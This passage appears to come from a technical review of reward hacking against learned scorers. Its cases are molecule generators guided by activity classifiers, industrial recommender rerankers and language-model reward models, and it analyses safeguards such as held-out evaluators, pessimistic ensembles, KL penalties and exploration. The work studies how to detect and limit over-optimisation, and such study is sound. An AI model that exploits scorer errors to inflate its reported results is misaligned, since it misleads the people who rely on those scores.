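Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, repeated the experiment and argued that the gap was present before any optimisation. They held out a tenth of the molecules from all three classifiers and added close chemical variants to make the comparison less noisy. No generator had produced these molecules, yet those with the highest guiding scores had much lower data control scores. The average difference reached about 0.3. For EGFR, one of the proteins, held-out molecules with guiding scores of 0.5 to 0.6 had data control scores below 0.2.

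Such disagreement is unsurprising because the data sets contain few active molecules (40 of 842, 140 of 667 and 59 of 842). A classifier trained on half of the EGFR data therefore has only about 20 active examples to learn from. Two classifiers can be about equally accurate overall but rank different molecules highest. Selecting the molecules that one classifier scores highest then produces a gap through the optimiser's curse, even if the generator is working normally.

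To test whether this explains the whole gap, Langevin and colleagues estimated the control scores to expect at each stage of optimisation, using held-out molecules with guiding scores similar to those of the generated molecules. The observed control scores did not fall below the resulting 95% range, so the classifiers' earlier disagreement could account for the entire gap.

This test is lenient, though. As described, the range covers 95% of individual molecules, but the main curve compared with it is based on averages over many molecules. An average can be clearly lower than expected and still lie inside that range. The EGFR comparison also has no held-out molecules with guiding scores above about 0.6, so it doesn't show what to expect from generated molecules that score higher.

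Disagreement between the guiding and control scores before optimisation also explains an inflated guiding score more easily than a falling control score. If held-out molecules with higher guiding scores tend to have at least slightly higher control scores, optimisation within the same population should raise both. A falling control score would then suggest that the generator is producing molecules unlike those in that population.

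### What happened when the classifiers agreed

Langevin and colleagues next built two tasks in which the classifiers agreed on held-out molecules. For the protein ALDH1, they paired similar molecules and split each pair between the two halves of the data. For JAK2, one of the original proteins, they made the classifiers less sensitive to individual examples by doubling the number of trees to 200 and requiring at least three molecules in each final branch. The same three generators then produced no major gap between the guiding and control scores.

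This supports the claim that poor data and unstable classifiers caused much of the original problem. But the new experiment also started the generators from held-out molecules in the classifiers' own data, whereas the original study used random molecules from a large chemical database. Langevin and colleagues argue that the original choice created a mismatch with the training data. Their result therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the classifiers and how much from starting closer to their training data.

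Pairing similar molecules also makes the data control less independent. The two ALDH1 classifiers learned from closely matched sets of 64 molecules, so they were likely to make the same mistakes, like two simulators trained on halves of one company's logs.

The generated molecules suggest that the classifiers did share mistakes. In the ALDH1 task, the control scores tracked the guiding score, yet some molecules had repeated rings and long chains that Langevin and colleagues describe as highly unlike drugs. They accept that the generators may still exploit errors in the classifiers, but they treat implausible chemistry as a separate problem. For someone who wants a usable drug, the two problems are the same, because all three classifiers can give a high score to a molecule that a chemist would reject.

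The dispute is partly about which kind of error matters more. Langevin and colleagues emphasise noise that affects ordinary molecules with high scores, while the original study emphasises molecules that a search finds because the classifier is wrong about them. Both can occur in the same experiment. Later work still treats the second kind of error as a serious risk. *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* (2025) links it to molecules that stray from a predictor's training data. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* (2026) describes it as more dangerous when the score guides generation than when it only ranks finished molecules.

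### What the recommender experiments leave open

None of the recommender experiments described earlier cleanly measured whether the true score starts to fall as training continues. Huang and colleagues compared training in two different simulators, but did not compare shorter and longer training in the same one. AliExpress's strategy 3 did well on a ranking metric rather than on a learned simulator's score.

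Researchers could test this directly in the world that Huzhang and colleagues built. They could save copies of EG-Rerank throughout training, continue well past the usual stopping point, and score every copy with both the evaluator and the rule. Repeating this with logs from a competent older system would show whether missing combinations make the true score peak sooner.

Until then, comparing the existing experiments gives some indication of when a reversal is likely.

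| Experiment | Data behind the proxy | Strength of the search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Up to 90,000 comparisons of the generator's own answers | Best of up to 60,000, or reinforcement learning | Gold score rises, then falls |
| Aouad and colleagues | Up to 300,000 comparisons | Best of up to 8,192, or an equivalent reweighting | More data gives a higher peak |
| Renz and colleagues | A few hundred molecules | Repeated search guided by the classifier | Control scores lag and sometimes fall |
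| Huzhang and colleagues | 300,000 random lists | Reinforcement learning, about as strong as the best of 500 | True score is highest for the most optimised method |

EG-Rerank combined a large data set with a fairly modest search. Comparing its search with best-of-500 sampling is reasonable because reinforcement learning and best-of-n look similar at equal proxy scores. The shorter limit from the simplified theory, about 2,000 candidates for 300,000 comparisons, is still well above 500. The theory doesn't describe slates well enough to prove that EG-Rerank was safe, but EG-Rerank's continued improvement is unsurprising. The molecule generators searched much harder relative to what their classifiers had learned.

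Where optimisation starts matters as much as how long it runs. The 2022 study trained its reward models on answers from the same language model it then optimised, so optimisation began where the proxy had data. EG-Rerank's evaluator was trained on random lists, so every combination had some chance of appearing in its training data. If a simulator is built from an older recommender's logs, a new generator may produce slates unlike those in the logs even before its first training step. Measuring how far the generator has moved from its own starting point would not detect this.

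The curves from language models also start with a rise in the true score, because those reward models are right more often than wrong about ordinary answers. Optimising against a slate simulator may not produce this initial rise. With the simulator that misses the competition between A and B, even the mildest selection lowers the true score. Stopping early limits the damage in that case, but the true score is highest with no optimisation at all.

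## Which safeguards keep a simulator's score meaningful?

When a learned simulator imitates a hand-written user model, researchers can score the finished slates with the hand-written model instead. They can still use the simulator for things the hand-written model can't provide, such as item embeddings, but its errors no longer inflate the score.

Bai, Guan and Wang (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Training for Online Recommendation*, tested a recommender in this way. Their artificial world has 10 user states and 50 items. The recommender shows ten items at a time, and a simulated user chooses one and then either continues the session or leaves. A neural network learns to imitate these users from logged sessions, and the recommender trains on both the logs and the network's responses. For the final score, Bai and colleagues ran the trained recommender in the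 artificial world and counted its rewards. It earned more than the alternatives in every setting except one, in which 10,000 logged sessions came from random recommendations. Because the final score didn't depend on the network's responses, the network's errors could make the recommender worse but couldn't inflate its score.

Re-scoring does not correct errors in the formula itself. The cascade model described earlier gives (A,B) 0.80 expected clicks, more than any other pair, although the true score is 0.7. A generator that always showed (A,B) would therefore get the highest possible score when re-scored by the cascade model.

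### A second simulator

Logs of real users don't include a known formula for user behaviour against which to check the score. Developers can instead train two simulators on separate parts of the logs, using one to guide the generator and keeping the other for the final score. The generator may then exploit accidental errors in the first simulator, but there is no particular reason to expect the same errors in the second.

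*Reasoning While Recommending* uses the same evaluator to reward the generator during training and to provide one of the test scores. On an advertising data set, the paper's model, EGLR, beats PRM, which learns only from logged feedback, by 7.6% on the evaluator's score and by 0.3% on NDCG over the top ten positions. The paper attributes such differences to reinforcement learning's better performance on unseen lists, but they would also appear if the evaluator's score were inflated more for EGLR than for PRM. An evaluator that no model had trained against would help distinguish the two explanations.

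How much inflation a second simulator removes depends on how many errors it shares with the first. Suppose simulator j's error on slate s is

eⱼ(s) = c(s) + uⱼ(s)

where c is common to all simulators and uⱼ is independent for each. In the earlier example with normal errors, the best of 1,000 candidates had an average proxy score of 4.6 and a true score of 2.3. If c and uⱼ contribute equally to the variance of the error, a second simulator scores the same winners at 3.4. It removes half of the inflation. The gap between the two simulators' scores is 1.1, so a developer who took that gap as the inflation would underestimate it by half.

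In the molecule experiments, a model trained on separate data revealed a larger gap than one trained with only a new random seed. But AliExpress's separately trained evaluator, which had the same design as the one used in training, still predicted gains of up to 4.5 times the measured ones. An evaluator with a different design, such as a simple click formula fitted to the logs, would share fewer errors with the one used in training, but it couldn't make up for combinations missing from the logs.

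### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

A developer with several simulators can also use all of them to choose slates. A *lower confidence bound* subtracts their disagreement from their average:

L(s) = ḡ(s) − λ × sd(s)

Here ḡ(s) is the simulators' average prediction, sd(s) is the standard deviation of their predictions, and λ sets the degree of pessimism. Suppose three simulators predict 1.1, 1.1 and 0.9 clicks for (A,B), and all predict 1.0 for (A,C). (A,B) has the higher average, 1.03. With λ = 1, its score falls to 0.92 while (A,C) stays at 1.0, so the generator correctly chooses (A,C).

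Pessimism has a useful guarantee if L(s) never exceeds the true score f(s). Let s′ be the slate with the highest L and s\* the truly best slate. Then f(s′) ≥ L(s′) ≥ L(s\*), and therefore

f(s\*) − f(s′) ≤ f(s\*) − L(s\*)

The earlier bound on lost clicks included the simulator's overestimate of the chosen slate. The new bound omits that term and depends only on how far L underestimates the best slate.

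The guarantee fails when all the simulators make the same mistake. If none was trained on slates with A beside B, all three may predict 1.1 clicks for the pair. Their standard deviation is then zero, so L(A,B) is also 1.1 for any λ, and the generator shows the worst slate. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows mathematically that disagreement carries information only about evaluators' individual errors, not about an error they all share. The paper also cites experiments in which ensembles often reduced over-optimisation, especially when their members already differed before reward-model training.

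The table extends the example with equal shared and independent errors. In every row, the system picks the best of 1,000 candidates.

| Choice of slate and scoring | Reported score | True score | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator chooses and scores | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| One simulator chooses, another scores | 3.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| The average of five chooses and scores | 4.1 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
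| The average of unlimited simulators chooses and scores | 4.0 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

A second scorer gives a more accurate estimate of how good the same slates are, while an ensemble also finds better slates. An ensemble of five simulators achieves about three quarters of the improvement that an unlimited number would bring. The error that the simulators share keeps the true score below the 3.2 that a perfect simulator would reach.

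*GoalRank* (2025), which describes a reranker used at Kuaishou, instead relies on the order of lists whose scores are far apart. It treats the evaluator's score as the true reward plus a bias, so the order of two lists is certain to be right if their scores differ by more than their biases do. In the three-item example, the biases of (A,B) and (A,C) differ by 0.4 clicks and their scores by only 0.1, so a developer who knew the size of the bias would ignore that comparison. In practice the bias is unknown, and a large error can itself produce a wide gap between two scores.

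Some rerankers also standardise the evaluator's scores within a group of candidate lists, as *ReAlign* (2026) does. This removes any error that is the same for every list in the group, but not errors that favour particular lists.

### Staying close to the logged slates

Another approach lets the simulator keep its errors and discourages the generator from going where they are likely to be large. A common method subtracts β × KL(π‖μ) from the generator's average proxy score, where π is the generator, μ is the system behind the logs, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best generator under this rule shows slate s with a probability proportional to

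μ(s) × exp(g(s) / β)

Suppose the logs contain (A,B) 1% of the time and split the rest evenly between the other pairs, and the simulator mistakenly predicts 1.1 clicks for (A,B). With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, the generator shows (A,B) only 4% of the time and (A,C) 70%. The generator's true score is 0.96, slightly better than the old system's 0.95. With β = 0.01, the penalty is too weak to stop the generator from showing (A,B) almost always.

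The same penalty lowers the true score when the best slate is rare in the logs. Suppose the simulator is exactly right, but (A,C), the best slate, makes up 1% of the logs and the other pairs share the rest. With β = 0.1, the generator shows (A,C) only 5% of the time, and its true score is 0.88 instead of the 1.0 it could have reached.

Bai and colleagues multiply each simulated reward by a discriminator network's estimate of the probability that the session is real. For an ideal discriminator, this multiplier is 1/(1 + w), where w is the session's density in the generator's output divided by its density in the logs. A session ten times as common in the generator's output as in the logs keeps 9% of its reward, and one that never occurs in the logs keeps none, even if users would enjoy it.

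The evidence that a discriminator reduces a simulator's errors is thin. On real shopping data, the recommender ranked the item the user clicked first 6.8% of the time with the discriminator and 6.4% without it, a difference within the reported variation. Bai and colleagues found a clearer improvement over the top ten items. Their artificial world would have been a better place to measure the effect, but they did not include a recommender that used simulated responses without a discriminator in that comparison. In a test with random training lists, the discriminator in EG-Rerank+ removed less than 2% of the inflation.

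*PSG*, also from Kuaishou, combines the evaluator's reward with two restraints. A KL penalty compares the generator with its own previous version, which limits the size of each update but not how far the generator can drift over many updates. A separate imitation loss pulls the generator towards the logs by training it to reproduce lists that users saw.

Removing the imitation loss lowers NDCG on MovieLens-1M from 0.755 to 0.645, while removing the evaluator's reward lowers it to 0.723. The test measures whether the model recovers the last six items in a user's history, so it favours imitation and can't show whether the imitation loss reduced score inflation. The 0.723 figure is also doubtful because all four published results without the evaluator's reward match those for GoalRank, a different model, to four decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

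### Learning from the generator's own slates

A developer can also show some of the generator's slates to users, record the responses and retrain the simulator. Large errors can be found with few showings. After about 33 showings, the average number of clicks for (A,B) would typically be three standard errors below the 1.0 that (A,C) gets. Estimating the average inflation over all of a generator's slates takes about as many showings as measuring a single slate, even if the showings are spread over many slates.

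Retraining corrects overestimates more readily than underestimates. The generator shows users slates that the simulator overrates, and their responses provide the data to correct the mistake. If the simulator predicts 0.5 clicks for the slate (A,C) instead of the correct 1.0, the generator never shows it, so the error stays.

Bai and colleagues saw a related problem when they alternated between collecting new interactions and retraining over 20 rounds, with 200 new sessions per round. Their recommender improved faster than one that reused the same data without a learned user model. But it was hard to get it to recommend a larger share of the ten best items, because it kept showing items it had already identified as good.

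When an evaluator chooses which lists users see, its choices decide which responses enter its future training data. Occasional random choices can break this cycle. *Comprehensive List Generation for Multi-Generator Reranking* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Kuaishou in which several generators each propose a list and an evaluator picks one. To counter selection bias, the system has a small probability of showing a randomly chosen proposal instead.

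Such randomness also makes reweighted logs more useful. If nine generators propose one list each and the system chooses at random in 1% of requests, every proposal has at least a 0.11% chance of appearing. Developers can then use these logs to test another evaluator on the same proposals, but not on lists that no generator proposes. In such a test no weight exceeds 900, compared with 10³⁰ for arbitrary slates of ten items.

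Yang and colleagues give neither the probability they use nor a comparison with a system that never chooses at random. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems*, consider traditional online exploration impractical for recommendation and advertising because a very poor decision could be expensive. The risk is smaller when the system chooses only among lists that competent generators have proposed. But the retrained simulator will have its own errors, which further optimisation can find, so the system has to keep collecting user responses.

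### What Kuaishou and Meituan do

The rerankers that Kuaishou and Meituan described in 2025 and 2026 rely mainly on more accurate evaluators and live tests. In *You Only Evaluate Once*, Meituan's Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) object that the generator–evaluator approach depends heavily on the evaluator's accuracy. Their model, YOLOR, drops the generator and scores all 40,320 orderings of eight items. This takes less than 50 milliseconds because the orderings share so many parts that the model computes only 107 pieces of context and reuses them. The exhaustive search always finds the list that the evaluator scores highest, even if that list ranks first only because of an evaluator error, so YOLOR depends on its evaluator's accuracy at least as much as the generator–evaluator approach does.

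Wang and colleagues also improved the evaluator. It analyses groups of two, four and eight neighbouring items, and an extra loss trains it to separate clicked from unclicked items on the same page. Within a page, it scores a clicked item above an unclicked one 77.5% of the time. This falls to 76.2% without the group analysis and to 76.3% without the extra loss. All three figures come from lists that users had already seen, so they are weak evidence about the evaluator's errors on new orderings.

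Meituan returned to a generator with NSGR, the model introduced in *Next-Scale Generative Reranking*. The paper says of earlier generators, including List-CVAE, that "the consistency issue between the generator and the evaluator remains unresolved". Consistency means that the generator finds the lists its evaluator scores highest. NSGR improves it by comparing each generated list with neighbours that differ by a swap, and rewarding changes that the evaluator scores higher. Its lists reach the evaluator's top 1% in 86% of cases, against 77% without this comparison. The evaluator is equally accurate in both versions, because the change affects only the generator. Better consistency therefore means stronger optimisation against the evaluator, and if the evaluator is wrong about the lists it scores highest, a more consistent generator shows users more of them.

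So far, stronger search has mostly paid off in live tests:

| New system | Compared with | Live result |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOR, Meituan | PIER, which scores a shortlist of orderings | Click rate +5.13%, sales value +7.64% |
| NSGR with 8 candidate items, Meituan | YOLOR with 8 items | Click rate −0.42%, sales value −1.02% |
| NSGR with 20 candidate items, Meituan | YOLOR with 8 items | Click rate +2.89%, sales value +3.15% |
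| Three generators, Kuaishou | PIER with 50 lists | Watch time +0.48% |
| PSG, Kuaishou | GoalRank | Time on the platform +0.18% |

The comparison between PSG and GoalRank is the most informative about search because both used the same evaluator. A generator that produced better candidates for that evaluator also kept users on the platform longer. The PSG paper gives 0.1% as the platform's usual threshold for adopting a new model.

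NSGR's small loss with eight items fits the same pattern. In an offline test with eight items, YOLOR always found the list the evaluator scored highest, while NSGR's lists averaged 0.978 on a scale where the best is 1. If the evaluator's top-scoring lists were mostly mistakes, missing some of them should have helped NSGR. But the two systems have different evaluators, and the paper doesn't report whether the loss was statistically significant.

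None of these tests reports the gain the evaluator predicted, so they can't show how much the evaluator inflated the scores. Companies are also more likely to publish systems that succeeded, so a reranker whose live results fell as its evaluator's score rose would probably not appear in the table.

### A test for List-CVAE

The formula behind List-CVAE's simulated tests makes it possible to measure inflation directly. The smaller of the two published tests, with 100 items and ten positions, would be a good place to start:

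1. Draw the attractiveness of each item and the table of multipliers. Use the formula to generate responses to random slates, train the response network on them, and report its error on held-out slates.
2. Produce slates with List-CVAE and with each greedy baseline. For each method, keep the slate with the highest network score out of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 candidates. As an extreme case, start from a random slate and keep replacing single items as long as the network's score rises.
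3. Score every selected slate with both the network and the formula, and plot the two averages and their difference, the inflation, against the number of candidates.
4. Compare the order of the methods under the two scores at each strength of search.
5. Repeat everything with new multipliers and newly trained networks, since one network's errors might happen to favour one method.

Testing a simulator at several search strengths matters because it can be adequate for a light search and fail under a heavier one. For language models, *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) found that a weaker evaluator became more prone to wrong choices as the number of candidates grew from 16 to 64.

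For two methods with proxy scores g₁ and g₂ and inflations I₁ and I₂, the true difference is

f₁ − f₂ = (g₁ − g₂) − (I₁ − I₂)

If the network scores List-CVAE 2 clicks higher than a baseline, List-CVAE is actually better as long as the network inflates its score by less than 2 clicks more than it inflates the baseline's.

Two more variations would answer questions the paper leaves open. Training List-CVAE once on the formula's responses and once on the network's would show how much the source of the responses matters. Giving it its own embeddings instead of the network's would show how many of its mistakes the shared embeddings hide. The same experiment could compare the safeguards by adding a second network, a pessimistic ensemble or a round of retraining on the generator's slates and measuring how much the true score rises.

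The test needs little computation. The table has 10² × 100² = 10⁶ entries, or about 4 megabytes, and scoring a slate with the formula takes 45 multiplications. Scoring 100,000 slates for each of 20 combinations of method and search strength takes 90 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in about a second. Training the networks and searching with them would take nearly all of the time. The test is still practical with 1,000 items, where inflation should be larger because each pair of items appears so rarely in the network's training data.
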